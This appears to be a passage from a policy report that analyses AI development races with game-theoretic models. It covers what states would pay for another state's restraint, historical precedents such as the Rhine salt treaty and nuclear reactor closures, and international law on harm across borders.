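States can reduce the chance of catastrophe by spending more time on safety. Tan assumes that each further period of research removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk. If research halved the risk every two years, a two-year delay would cut it from 20 to 10 per cent, which would be worth 100 to each state in the example. Neither state can get that benefit if the other would use the two years to deploy first.

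Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model this trade-off between speed and safety, assuming that a disaster leaves every team with nothing. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) summarises the model's rules: precautions make a team less likely to finish first, all other teams stop once one succeeds, and only the winner's precautions affect the chance of disaster.

An invented example shows how these rules work and what changes if the disaster is local. Two teams each choose a safety level between 0 and 1, the chance that their system is safe. Team 1 starts with a lead of 0.2, each unit of safety reduces a team's progress by one unit, and team 1 wins ties. Winning safely is worth 1, surviving as the loser is worth 0.5, and a disaster leaves both with 0. Each team knows the other's position in the race.

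Team 1 then chooses a safety level of 0.4 and team 2 chooses 0.2, so team 1 just wins. Team 2 could overtake by cutting its safety slightly, but its expected payoff would then be just under 0.2, and it already expects 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from losing. The chance of disaster is 60 per cent. In general, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by what a team loses by coming second, up to a maximum of 1, so a lead of 0.5 would be enough for complete safety here.

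Now suppose a disaster ruins only the team that causes it, and the loser gets 0.5 whether or not one happens. Team 2 will not reduce its safety below 0.5 to win, because losing guarantees it 0.5. Team 1 can therefore choose 0.7 and still finish first, which halves the chance of disaster to 30 per cent. As in Tan's model, local harm makes losing safer, so teams take less risk to win.

But this depends on second place being worth something. If the loser gets nothing even when the winner's system works, team 1 chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent, whether or not the harm is shared.

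### When only the careless team suffers

In the main version of *To regulate or not*, a disaster harms only the team that cut corners, but careless teams can still take over. Two teams work through a fixed number of development rounds. A careful team pays a small cost each round and moves at speed 1. A careless team pays nothing and moves at a faster speed s, but with probability p it suffers a setback that destroys all its gains. The first team to finish wins a large prize, and teams that finish together share it. Teams can also earn a small income each round, which a careless team loses for that round if caught.

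The paper models a population of teams that tend to copy whichever strategies earn more. Some teams are always careful, some are always careless, and others start out careful and then copy what their opponent did in the previous round.

In a short race the prize matters far more than the income along the way. Suppose careless teams are 50 per cent faster, a careless winner has a 60 per cent chance of a setback, and a careful team that won alone would earn an average of 100 per round. A careless winner finishes in two thirds of the time, which would raise its earnings to 150 per round, but it keeps the money only 40 per cent of the time, so it averages 60. The table shows one team's average payoff, ignoring the small income along the way.

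| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **It is careful** | 50 | 0 |
| **It is careless** | 60 | 30 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though each careless team bears the whole 60 per cent risk itself. The paper finds two thresholds for a short race:

- Two careful teams do better than two careless ones if p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33 per cent here.
- Careful strategies prevail in the population only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), which is 78 per cent here.

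The second threshold is the point at which a careful team does as well as a careless one against an opponent that is equally likely to be either. Between 33 and 78 per cent, all the teams would be better off being careful, but they learn to be careless. With five teams per race, the second threshold rises to 94 per cent, because it is more likely that at least one will cut corners and win.

Personal risk doesn't guarantee caution here because a careful team that loses the race gets almost nothing. A careless team that suffers a setback is no worse off than the careful loser, so it has little to lose by taking the risk. The careful team doesn't win the prize even if its careless rival suffers a setback. If it did, the upper threshold would fall from 78 to about 54 per cent, according to a calculation that is not in the paper. A state differs from these teams if it could lose cities and people,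 not just a prize it hasn't yet won.

The paper's supplement covers the case where a careless team's disaster also harms its careful rival. In a short race, this leaves the risk thresholds unchanged, because a careful team that loses has almost nothing for the disaster to destroy. In a long race, where the income in each round matters more than the distant prize, the shared harm encourages carelessness. With the paper's usual figures and no detection, its formulas imply that always-careful teams prevail over always-careless ones when the risk exceeds 64 per cent if only the careless team is harmed, or 74 per cent if the harm is fully shared.

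*To regulate or not* counts some of the extra risk-taking in a long race as an improvement, because teams benefit from faster innovation when disasters are unlikely. But it measures welfare by the teams' average payoff, which leaves out any harm to states that are not competing.

How often teams develop AI unsafely also depends on who competes with whom. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) ran the same race on networks in which a few teams compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe development became much less common in almost all the conditions they tried. A regular grid, where every team has the same number of competitors, made hardly any difference. This result may be useful for regulating an industry, but it has little bearing on a race between two governments.

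### Reckless competitors and shared catastrophe

Polborn's model is closer to Tan's, because a catastrophe harms every competitor equally. Each player chooses how many restrictions to put on its technology. Fewer restrictions make the technology more powerful, but a catastrophe follows if any player goes beyond an unknown critical point. The least careful player therefore sets the risk for everyone. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and a player with more powerful technology is more likely to win it.

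A player that is more careful than the most reckless player gains nothing, because it bears the same risk with a weaker technology. So in any stable outcome where each player chooses a definite level of recklessness, all players choose the same level. Whether a level is stable depends only on the player that values victory most, since that player has the strongest reason to be more reckless. The outcome in which every player is completely reckless is always stable.

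More careful outcomes can be stable too. The table shows the chance of catastrophe in the safest stable outcome, using Polborn's numerical example, in which a catastrophe is ten times as bad as victory is good. A player whose technology is 10 per cent more powerful than its only rival's wins 57 per cent of the time in the first column of results and 95 per cent of the time in the second.

| Number of competitors | A small advantage helps a little | A small advantage is nearly decisive |
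|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

A single developer would take no risk in this example. Two rivals are the worst case, because adding more rivals makes a small relaxation of safety less likely to win the prize, while each player still loses as much in a catastrophe. Polborn's result requires that no player values victory more than it fears catastrophe.

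More competitors make matters worse in *To regulate or not* but better in Polborn, so the claim that a crowded race is safer should be treated with caution. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a later paper that Polborn co-wrote, also conflicts with that claim. It models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms in the model race even though they expect achieving artificial general intelligence to leave them worse off, much like the states in Tan's suicide region. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms also shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk of doom.

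The catastrophe in Polborn's 2025 model is as widely shared as the one in Tan's, but the loss does not always cancel out of a player's decision. If all players are equally careful, one that relaxes its restrictions creates a new risk and bears that risk too. If the others are already completely reckless, a player's own care changes nothing, which is the situation Tan assumes. Polborn suggests that players may settle on the safest stable outcome, and notes that they would if they moved in turn rather than all at once.

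### When competitors can slow down together

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time, from a complete pause to a full race. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster can strike only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

Fudenberg and Koh compare racing with a strategy they call pacing, in which firms that are level with each other and with safety research advance only as fast as that research. A firm that falls behind races to catch up, and the leader may slow down or pause to let it.

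Suppose that a firm developing at full speed raises its own profits by 20 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent, and that safety research advances at half that speed. Suppose too that the risk of disaster is constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give these results:

| Annual risk of disaster | Stable strategies |
|---|---|
| Below about 5% | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
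| About 5% to 10% | Both racing and pacing |
| Above about 10% | Pacing, but not unrestrained racing |

If both firms race, their profits grow about 5 percentage points a year faster than if both pace, so racing is better for both when the annual risk is below about 5%. A firm that slows down alone gives up about 10 points of growth, so if the annual risk is above about 10%, a leader gains by slowing for a while even when its rival keeps racing. In this model, greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain, whereas in Tan's it has no effect on when a state deploys. Faster safety research and more patient firms also favour pacing.

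In the middle range, firms can enforce pacing by threatening to race for ever if either stops pacing. The threat is weaker if a firm can hide its progress, because it can build up a lead before its rival notices. In the example, with future profits discounted at 12 per cent a year and an annual risk of 6 per cent, pacing holds if progress stays hidden for no more than about three years. At an annual risk of 8 per cent, the limit is about eleven years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, working inside each firm, could shorten the time that progress stays hidden.

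Fudenberg and Koh also note that pacing would be easier if the firms cared about more than their own profits. A state that feared for its population would therefore have reason to slow down at a lower annual risk than these firms would.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a different conclusion from Tan mainly because their models differ on what happens when a competitor waits. In Tan's model, the leader wins nearly everything by taking a single irreversible step, and a state that holds back cannot stop its rival from taking it. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no final victory. If a leader pauses, the danger ends once safety research catches up, unless its rival has raced ahead in the meantime. The rival may slow down too, and if it does not cooperate, the leader can start again. Tan's model is the better guide if one secret deployment would settle the contest, and Fudenberg and Koh's is better if capabilities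 grow in stages that others can see.

Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk soon supported Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development. This is some evidence that leading developers do not regard a rival's next step as inevitable, although endorsing a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out while a competitor is close behind.

Pacing also depends on whether a disaster would harm the leader itself. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model would have little reason to slow down if the harm fell mostly on countries outside the race.

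## What states would pay for another state's restraint

A state whose AI accidents would fall mostly on other countries has little reason of its own to slow down, but those countries could pay it to do so. This can work only if some sum is large enough for the developer to accept and small enough to leave the payers better off. The developer will accept less if an accident would also do it serious harm, and other countries will offer more if the accident would do more harm to them.

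### The lowest price and the highest offer

The least that a builder with no rival would accept for not building is what it expects to gain by going ahead:

(1 − p)r − ph.

If this is negative, the state would stop without being paid.

If the builder stops, the other states avoid an expected loss of pE but give up an expected gain of (1 − p)w. The most they would pay between them is

pE − (1 − p)w.

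The price and the offer below are based on the same numbers as before (r = 100, h = 400, E = 3,600 and w = 0).

| Chance of catastrophe | Least the builder accepts | Most the others pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 36 | No deal |
| About 2.4% | 88 | 88 | A deal is just possible |
| 5% | 75 | 180 | Deal |
| 10% | 50 | 360 | Deal |
| 20% | 0 | 720 | The builder is indifferent |
| 25% | Nothing | 900 | The builder stops unpaid |

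Payments can therefore change the outcome only when the accident risk is between 2.4 per cent, the world's threshold, and 20 per cent, the builder's own. Below 2.4 per cent, the system's benefit to the world exceeds the expected loss from an accident, so failing to reach a deal does no harm on average. At a 10 per cent risk, any price between 50 and 360 would leave both sides better off. The formulas don't determine the price within that range, and a builder able to wait might get most of the 360.

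Other states can also pay the builder to delay or to work more safely. Cutting the risk from 10 to 5 per cent is worth 25 to the builder and 180 to everyone else. If the delay needed to do this would cost the builder 60, the builder would need at least 35 from the others, which is far less than the 180 they would gain.

If the harm is purely local, E is 0 and no other state has a safety reason to pay, whatever the value of p. Other states could still want the builder to stop because, for example, they fear its military power, but they would then be paying for protection from a working system rather than from an accident.

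Benefits abroad (w) also reduce what other states would offer when the harm is global. At a 10 per cent risk, a w of 100 lowers the most they would pay from 360 to 270. If w is above about 344, they will offer less than the lowest price the builder would accept.

### Subtracting the loss the builder avoids

A government that gives up AI loses the expected benefit but also avoids the expected loss to its own people, though it may claim compensation for everything it could have earned. At a 10 per cent risk, it gives up 90 and avoids a loss of 40, so its net loss is 50. At a 20 per cent risk, it gives up 80 and avoids 80, so it has no net loss to claim for, however valuable the technology might have been.

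How much to subtract depends on where the damage would fall. In the next table, total damage is always 4,000 and the risk is 10 per cent.

| Builder's share of the damage | Benefit given up | Own loss avoided | Least the builder accepts | Most the others pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 400 | Nothing | 0 |
| 10% | 90 | 40 | 50 | 360 |
| 1% | 90 | 4 | 86 | 396 |

When a larger share of the damage would fall abroad, the builder requires more money to hold back and other states are willing to pay more. A builder that would hardly suffer from its own accident can therefore demand the most for preventing it. Between the last two rows, the builder's minimum price and the other states' maximum offer both rise by 36. The total gain from a deal stays at 310, but the other states must pay at least 86 instead of 50.

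If the accident would kill everyone, by contrast, h is at its maximum. A state that acknowledges a serious risk of extinction has a weak claim to be paid for avoiding it. To justify a high price, it has to argue that its system would probably be safe, which gives other states less reason to pay.

### Who pays the bill?

Suppose that 180 states are equally exposed. At a 10 per cent risk, each expects to lose 2, so each would pay up to 2 to stop the builder. Split equally, the price of 50 comes to 0.28 each, so every state would be better off paying its share than facing the risk.

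The 180 states could still fail to raise the money, because the builder's restraint would protect all of them, including those that paid nothing. A state that expects the others to reach 50 without it has no selfish reason to contribute. Neither does a state that expects them to fall so far short that its own 2 would make no difference. Only a state that thinks its contribution would bring the total to 50 has a selfish reason to pay.

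It would help if each state pledged to pay its 0.28 only if all 180 sign. Every signature is then essential, and each signatory gains 1.72 on average. But one hostile or disorganised government could block the agreement. If the rules allowed, say, 20 states to stay out, many more than 20 would hope to be among them.

The problem is easier to solve when a few states are heavily exposed. China has about a sixth of the world's people, so it would bear about 17 per cent of the outside loss from an American accident that killed people everywhere at the same rate. In the example, its expected loss is about 63, so it would gain by paying the whole 50 itself, and the other states could be protected without paying. But a Chinese government might be unwilling to give that much to its main rival, since the United States could spend the money on weapons.

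### A state asked never to start building

Many states have no frontier AI project but could start one. If the harm from their accidents would be local, their restraint mainly protects their own citizens. States that already have a project would then lose nothing from those accidents, so if they urge others to stay out, the others may reasonably suspect that they want to protect their market or military lead.

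If the harm would be global, the newcomer's restraint protects everyone, including existing builders. Suppose a small country could build a system with the same r, h, E and 10 per cent risk as before. If losses followed population, the United States would bear about 4 per cent of the outside loss, an expected loss of 14. If they followed economic output, it would bear about a quarter, an expected loss of 90, and would gain by paying the newcomer's whole price of 50 even if nobody else contributed.

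The newcomer's restraint is worth less if the world already faces a similar danger. Suppose an existing builder is running a system with a 10 per cent chance of causing the same catastrophe. If the two risks are independent, the newcomer would add nine percentage points. Its price for staying out falls from 50 to 45, because it might never enjoy the benefits of building, and the others' offer falls from 360 to 324. If both systems have the same hidden flaw and would fail together, the newcomer adds no danger. It then wants 90 for staying out, since staying out no longer protects its own people, and the others have no safety reason to pay it anything.

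Restraint is also hard to sell if someone else would take the newcomer's place. Let q be the chance that an equally dangerous project goes ahead elsewhere if the newcomer's stops, and assume that only one of the two would run.

| Chance of a replacement (q) | Least the newcomer accepts | Most the others pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 360 |
| 60% | 74 | 144 |
| 80% | 82 | 72 |

No deal is possible above about 78 per cent. Paying one state at a time may therefore achieve little, and an agreement would have to include most of the states that can build.

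### Paying with technology

A state could accept a payment and build anyway. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines whether a leading state could do better by offering a lagging one technology in exchange for restraint. The paper is a preliminary draft that does not seem to have appeared in a journal.

In their model, two states can invest in AI research in every round, and the number of rounds is unlimited. Research costs money and sometimes produces a discovery. Each discovery brings immediate benefits, and one will turn out to be transformative AI, though nobody knows which. The state that reaches transformative AI first receives a lasting benefit, and the other suffers a lasting loss. Research by either state can also cause an accident that harms both. The model includes accidents that harm only the state doing the research in the cost of research.

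The states can agree that the laggard will do no research and that the leader, each time it makes a discovery, will give the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the agreement, both go back to racing. The laggard gets tested technology without paying for research, and the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. Both face fewer accidents because only the leader is trying out new designs.

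Local harm makes research less worthwhile for the laggard, which may then drop out without being offered anything in return. Harm that spreads gives the leader a reason to share its discoveries in exchange for the laggard's restraint. Without that risk, a leader that is far ahead has little to fear from the laggard and may keep its discoveries to itself. But Stafford and Trager find that if the laggard's accidents would harm the leader enough, the leader will keep sharing no matter how far behind the laggard is.

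When the everyday benefits of AI are large compared with the harm from accidents, the distance between the states matters more. In one numerical example, a laggard one discovery behind refuses the bargain because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader. With a gap of two discoveries, both states accept. With a gap of three or more, the leader is confident enough of winning to stop sharing. If the loss from coming second is only a quarter as large, the bargain fails at every distance because the leader no longer minds a race enough to share in order to avoid one.

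Sharing technology can sustain an agreement in cases where cash payments fail. A leader that pays in cash keeps its new knowledge, so its lead grows until the laggard has no hope of catching up and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this would quit the agreement and start racing while it still had a chance. The leader, expecting that, would stop paying even earlier, and by the same reasoning the agreement would fail from the start. A single large payment does no better, since the laggard could take it and continue its research. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to punish a leader that breaks its word. In other cases in the model, only cash works, and it also leaves the laggard further behind and so less able to rejoin the race later.

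Inspections help, but some bargains can hold without them. In one version of the model, the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, but the laggard may still comply if transformative AI is probably a long way off or if accidents are likely or very harmful. In those cases, the drawbacks of secret research would outweigh the benefits.

Stafford and Trager's main historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a simple ban on spreading the weapons. States close to being able to build a bomb objected, and the final treaty of 1968 promised them help with civilian nuclear energy. About 40 countries have since been capable of building nuclear weapons, and nine have them. Researchers disagree about how much the offer of technology contributed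 to this restraint. Some studies the paper cites find that states that received civilian help were more likely to seek weapons. AI could present the same problem if the knowledge in a harmless product also helped its recipient build a dangerous one.

A more serious limitation for exposed states is that the bargain stops only the laggard. The leader can continue its research, whatever danger that creates. Stafford and Trager count only the two competitors' gains and losses, and they acknowledge that a total ban on some research might be better for humanity. Exposed states could not use the same method to stop the leader, because its AI is already better than any they could share.

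### What states have paid for restraint before

States have often offered their neighbours money or other benefits to stop harming them. Dieperink (2010), in *International water negotiations under asymmetry*, cites a count of 27 treaties on one-sided cross-border pollution, in 22 of which the downstream state offered a payment or some other benefit.

Dieperink's case is salt pollution in the Rhine. From 1931, state-owned potash mines in Alsace dumped waste salt into the river, which damaged Dutch crops and drinking water. France gained from the mines and suffered little of the harm, so in this report's terms h was small and E was large. The Dutch preferred that the polluter pay, but during the talks they agreed to share the cost. France had argued that the mines were too weak financially to pay alone and were not the river's only source of salt.

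In 1972 ministers agreed to divide the cost according to how much each country contributed to the pollution and how badly it wanted the salt reduced. The United Nations' *Convention on the protection of the Rhine against pollution from chlorides* (1985), which the states signed in 1976, applied the same shares to a first project costing 132 million French francs, or about €20 million.

| Country | Share | Millions of francs |
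|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 34% | 44.9 |
| Germany | 30% | 39.6 |
| France | 30% | 39.6 |
| Switzerland | 6% | 7.9 |

The state causing the harm therefore paid less than a third of the cost of reducing it. The money was meant to fund pumping part of the waste deep underground. The Netherlands, Germany and Switzerland paid soon after the signing, before the treaty required it, hoping to hurry France along. People in Alsace feared for their groundwater, and in December 1979 the French government decided not to put the treaty to parliament. The Dutch recalled their ambassador, and the Swiss took their money back in 1981. When the treaty finally took effect in 1985, the salt load at the Dutch border was at its peak. Drilling at one site then failed, and protesters occupied another.

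A cheaper agreement followed in 1991. France would store salt on land only when the river was too salty, at a cost of up to 400 million francs, and another 100 million would help divert salty water inside the Netherlands. All the states would share both costs. France stored much less salt than planned. The Germans stopped their yearly payments in 1995, but the Dutch kept paying and had to go to arbitration to get their money back. In 2004 the tribunal ordered France to return about 119 million francs. By Dieperink's figures, the storage reduced the mines' discharge by an average of 3.8 kilograms a second, compared with the 1976 treaty's target of 60. Salt levels did fall, mostly because of reductions elsewhere.

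The Dutch paid France in advance, which left them little control over what France did. Paying a state for restraint on AI could go wrong in the same way if its government accepted the money and then could not get its parliament, companies or army to cooperate. It would be safer for the paying states to pay in instalments, each dependent on inspected results.

The closure of Soviet-designed nuclear reactors went better. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, Western governments wanted the riskiest reactors in Eastern Europe shut, but the countries that ran them needed the electricity. In 1995 Ukraine agreed with the G7 group of rich democracies and the European Commission to close the Chernobyl plant in return for financial help, and it shut the last working reactor there in 2000. Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia closed eight reactors between them as a condition of joining the European Union.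 The European Court of Auditors, in *EU nuclear decommissioning assistance programmes in Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia* (2016), put the Union's support for those three countries at €3.8 billion from 1999 to 2020. An accident would have hurt the countries running the reactors first, but that risk had not been enough to make them stop. EU membership was probably worth far more to them than the money, and the Union could withhold membership until they committed to closure.

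Research on acid rain shows how theorists would set such payments. The economist Karl-Göran Mäler treated the problem as a game in which each country chooses how much sulphur to emit and the wind carries some of it abroad. *The acid rain game as a resource allocation process* (Kaitala, Mäler and Tulkens, 1993) applied the game to Finland, Russia and Estonia. The best joint plan would cut emissions by 77 per cent in Russia's Kola region and by 44 per cent in Estonia. Cuts were cheapest in Kola, and damage in neighbouring northern Finland counted about twenty times as much in the model as damage in Kola itself.

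The plan would have made the three countries 688 million Finnish marks better off in total, but Estonia would have been worse off without payments. The model therefore included simulated transfers of 297 million marks from Finland, which were never actually paid.

When Kaitala and colleagues doubled the value they assigned to sulphur damage in Estonia, the total gain rose to 717 million marks and the transfers fell to 286 million. Estonia received a smaller payment because it now gained more from its own cuts. The ph in the builder's price is the same subtraction.

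In 1985, 21 states agreed to a uniform rule that each would cut its sulphur emissions by 30 per cent. *Negotiating the Acid Rain Problem in Europe* (Albin, 1993) reports that three major exporters of acid rain stayed out, including the United States and Poland, and that Poland lacked the technology to comply. Equal cuts seemed fair, but they gave Poland no help with the cost. A rule that every state must stop AI development at the same level of capability would similarly burden some states much more than others.

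### Can anyone afford to pay a rich builder?

Finland was richer than Russia or Estonia, and the European Union was richer than the countries whose reactors it wanted closed, so a sum that was modest for the payer could matter a great deal to the recipient. By contrast, the leading AI builders, the United States and China, have the world's two largest economies, and most of the states exposed to their accidents are much poorer. The Rhine is a closer comparison because France was about as rich as its neighbours, but the payers there got less for their money than in any of the other precedents.

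The rough American figures used earlier are a $100 trillion gain from AI and a $1,280 trillion loss to the country itself in a catastrophe. At a 5 per cent risk, the United States would give up an expected $95 trillion by not building and avoid an expected loss of $64 trillion, so the least it would accept to stop is $31 trillion. That is roughly a third of what all other countries produce in a year. If the gain were only $10 trillion, the United States would stop without payment at that level of risk. With the same gain but a 0.5 per cent risk, it would want about $3.6 trillion.

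Most of the exposed states could not contribute much to sums like these. The formula for the highest offer measures what safety is worth to a state, but a poor country may not have that much money even if its survival is at stake. Its silence in a negotiation would then be weak evidence that it faced little danger.

Other states can offer a rich state that is developing AI things besides cash. Some can supply machines or materials needed for AI chips, some can offer access to large markets, and a rival developer can offer its own restraint. A rival's restraint may require the least sacrifice, because a state that races only for fear of coming second would give up little by stopping at the same time. A rival's promise is also easier to enforce than a payment, since either state can resume development if the other does.

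### Extortion and disputes about the danger

If states can earn money by not building AI, some may threaten to build it just to be paid. A government with no real interest in AI could spend 20 on a half-serious project and collect 50 for closing it. A state that already has a project could also bluff. At a 25 per cent risk, the builder in the example would stop without being paid, but the others may not know that. If they thought there was a one-in-ten chance that it would go ahead, they would pay up to 90 to rule that out, even though the builder would lose 25 on average by going ahead.

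Stafford and Trager's bargain has a similar weakness when the leader shares only with a laggard that is close behind. A more distant laggard then has a reason to catch up before negotiating. Their model leaves out this incentive because it takes the initial distance between the states as given.

Payers could avoid rewarding threats by paying every state that accepts inspection, whether or not it has threatened anyone. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers civilian nuclear help on this basis to all members without nuclear weapons. The payers then spend a lot on states that would never have built anything, but they can reduce that cost by offering benefits that are cheap to extend to one more country, such as access to a finished AI system. Spreading the benefits over many years gives states a reason to keep their promises, because a state that breaks its promise loses the remaining benefits.

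Nobody knows p, and a builder will usually think its system is safer than outsiders do. The two sides can still reach a deal. In the example, the builder's price is highest, at 100, when it sees no danger at all, and other states would pay that much once they put the risk above 2.8 per cent. A deal fails more easily if the outsiders are less worried than the builder. A builder that estimates the risk at 5 per cent wants 75, but others who estimate it at 2 per cent will offer only 72.

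Disagreement among the payers about the risk can also prevent a deal. Suppose 20 of the 180 exposed states believe the risk is 10 per cent and the rest believe it is close to zero. Even if none of the worried states tried to free-ride, together they would pay 40, which is less than the builder's lowest price.

### Threats instead of payments

Exposed states may use the threat of sabotage, rather than payment, to restrain a developing state. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that great powers are likely to sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction". The attacks could range from covert interference with model training to strikes on data centres, and the expectation of attack is supposed to deter every state from making such a bid.

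The price of restraint also shows how strong such a threat must be. At a 10 per cent risk, the builder expects to gain 50. Suppose successful sabotage would cost it an investment of 50. It would then give up the project if it thought the sabotage had at least an even chance of succeeding. A weaker threat could still reduce the payment it demanded. Sanctions that would cost it 30, for example, would lower that payment from 50 to 20.

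The threat is believable only if the state making it would carry it out. China's expected loss from the American system in the example was about 63, so it would gain about 31 from sabotage with an even chance of success. If it expected to lose more than that from retaliation, it would do better to pay or do nothing. Each of the 180 equally exposed states would gain only 1 from the same attack, and most such states could not carry it out. States can also free-ride on sabotage, since every exposed state becomes safer but only the attacker faces retaliation.

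States may also have motives for sabotage that payments do not address. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a rival would feel threatened whether the builder lost control of its system or kept control and used it to dominate others. If accidents harmed only the builder's own country, rivals would have no safety reason to pay it for restraint, but fear of domination would still give them a reason to attack it.

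## What a building state owes to the states it puts at risk

At a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, the builder in the running example would accept 50 to stop, and the exposed states would offer up to 360. Both figures assume that the builder has a right to go ahead. If the exposed states had a right not to be endangered, the builder would have to buy their permission, and 360 would be the least they would accept.

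### Who has to pay whom

The economist Ronald Coase described this reversal in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960). In one of his examples, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbouring farm and eat the crops. If the law allows this, the farmer can pay the rancher to keep fewer cattle. If the law forbids it, the rancher can pay the farmer for the lost crops. Coase argued that if bargaining cost them nothing, they would settle on the same number of cattle either way, and the law would affect only who paid.

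The same is true of the builder, with r at 100, h at 400, E at 3,600 and no gains abroad.

| Chance of catastrophe | Builder's expected gain | Others' expected loss | If the builder has a right to build | If the others have a right to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90 | 72 | It builds and pays nothing | It builds and pays 72 to 90 |
| 10% | 50 | 360 | It stops and receives 50 to 360 | It stops and receives nothing |

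Bargaining among 180 exposed states would be difficult, so in practice the rule could change the outcome. If the builder has a right to build, the exposed states may free-ride and fail to raise the 50. If the exposed states have a right to safety, any one of them can refuse. At a 2 per cent risk, the builder could pay every state's expected loss and have 18 left, but a single government holding out for 20 more would block a system that all the others had accepted. Wealth also matters, because a poor state that could not find 2 to prevent a danger might still turn down 200 to accept it.

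In these calculations, the right to build describes only bargaining power. Exposed states offer money because the builder is able to go ahead, and they would offer the same amount if it had no right to. The Netherlands helped pay to clean up France's salt pollution while still believing that the polluter should pay. Deciding what a state is owed, rather than what it can extract, requires an argument about fairness or law.

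### Reasons to pay for exposure

One argument for an obligation is that people in a country with no AI industry never agreed to the risk, unlike a passenger who boards a plane and accepts a small risk in return for the journey. But people often impose risks on strangers without their consent. Drivers endanger pedestrians daily and pay only if they hit one. In 1972 the legal theorist George Fletcher suggested a test of reciprocity, under which people owe compensation for harm from risks greater than those that others impose on them. If the same test applies to states, two builders that endanger each other equally owe each other little, but both would owe compensation to states that build nothing if an accident harmed them.

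The "polluter pays" principle, which governments endorsed in the Rio Declaration of 1992, adds an argument about incentives. If the builder had to pay the others' expected loss, pE, before switching on its system, it would stop at a risk of 2.4 per cent, which is also the world's threshold, instead of 20 per cent. The incentive would be the same even if the exposed states never received the money. This argument therefore supports charging the builder, but showing that those states should receive the money requires a further argument about fairness.

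The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a project to build superintelligence endangers everyone, including people who never agreed to it, so fairness requires at least that everyone get a share of the benefits. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader's summary of a later paper, gives a stronger version, that everyone should benefit in proportion.

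Sharing the benefits does not necessarily compensate other countries for the danger. A builder could give every country a tenth of its gains and still leave most of them worse off on average. Bostrom's argument sets a minimum for what the builder owes, and it is most persuasive if the gains are so large that the builder could give much of them away and barely miss what it gave.

Any payment for exposing other states to risk depends on the outside loss, E, not on the builder's own loss, h. For the same E, a builder that would not survive its own accident owes the others as much as one that would.

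### A state that has given up building

Suppose a state agrees not to build while an existing builder carries on, and each project would carry an independent 10 per cent risk of the same catastrophe. The state gives up an expected gain of 45 by staying out. It also faces an expected loss of 40 from the existing system, a 10 per cent chance of losing 400. It might therefore claim 45 for its restraint and 40 for its exposure. Any state protected by its restraint could reasonably help pay the 45, but only the builder creating the danger owes the 40.

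The two claims seem to contradict each other, since only the first assumes that states may build without paying. If every builder had to compensate the others in full, building at a 10 per cent risk would be a net loss, and the state would have given up nothing of value by not building. If every state could build without paying, the state would have no claim to compensation for its exposure to the risk.

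The claims are compatible under a treaty that lets some states build and forbids others to. An excluded state loses an option that its neighbour keeps, and also bears the risk its neighbour creates. The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides states in a similar way.

If harm is purely local, the second claim fails, because the existing builder's accident would not harm the other state. The first claim is much weaker, since nobody abroad has a safety reason to pay for the state's restraint. The builder still has obligations to its own citizens, but those fall under domestic law and human rights.

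### The duty to prevent harm abroad

International law gives neither the building state nor the states it puts at risk a complete right. Sulphur fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms in the United States. A tribunal held in its final decision, in 1941, that no state may allow fumes from its territory to do serious damage in another if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. Canada paid damages, and the smelter kept running under emission controls that the tribunal imposed.

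The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that reports to the United Nations General Assembly, developed this duty in draft articles in 2001. Under Article 3, the state where a hazardous activity takes place must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm abroad, or at least to minimise the risk. As UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* explains, this is a duty of conduct, so a state must make its best efforts but does not have to guarantee that no harm will occur.

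The articles suit AI well in some ways, because they cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm as well as those with a high probability of lesser harm. A state must assess the risk, notify the states likely to be affected and consult them if they ask. But those states have no veto, so if the talks fail, the first state may still authorise the activity as long as it takes their interests into account.

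The articles apply only to harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. An AI system that wrecked foreign turbines would probably qualify, but one that corrupted a foreign bank's records might not. The articles also cover only harm in places that another state controls, a limit restated in a resolution of the Institut de Droit International (2025), a society of international lawyers. This limit matters for the high seas but hardly for AI, since nearly everything an AI accident could damage is under some state's control.

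The commission had been working since 1978 on liability for acts that international law does not prohibit, and in 2006 it finished a set of principles on who should bear the loss when prevention fails. Under these principles, victims should receive prompt and adequate compensation. States should make the operator liable without proof of fault and require it to carry insurance or other financial security. If that is not enough, the state should ensure that more money is available. Compensation would therefore be due even if the builder's government had been careful.

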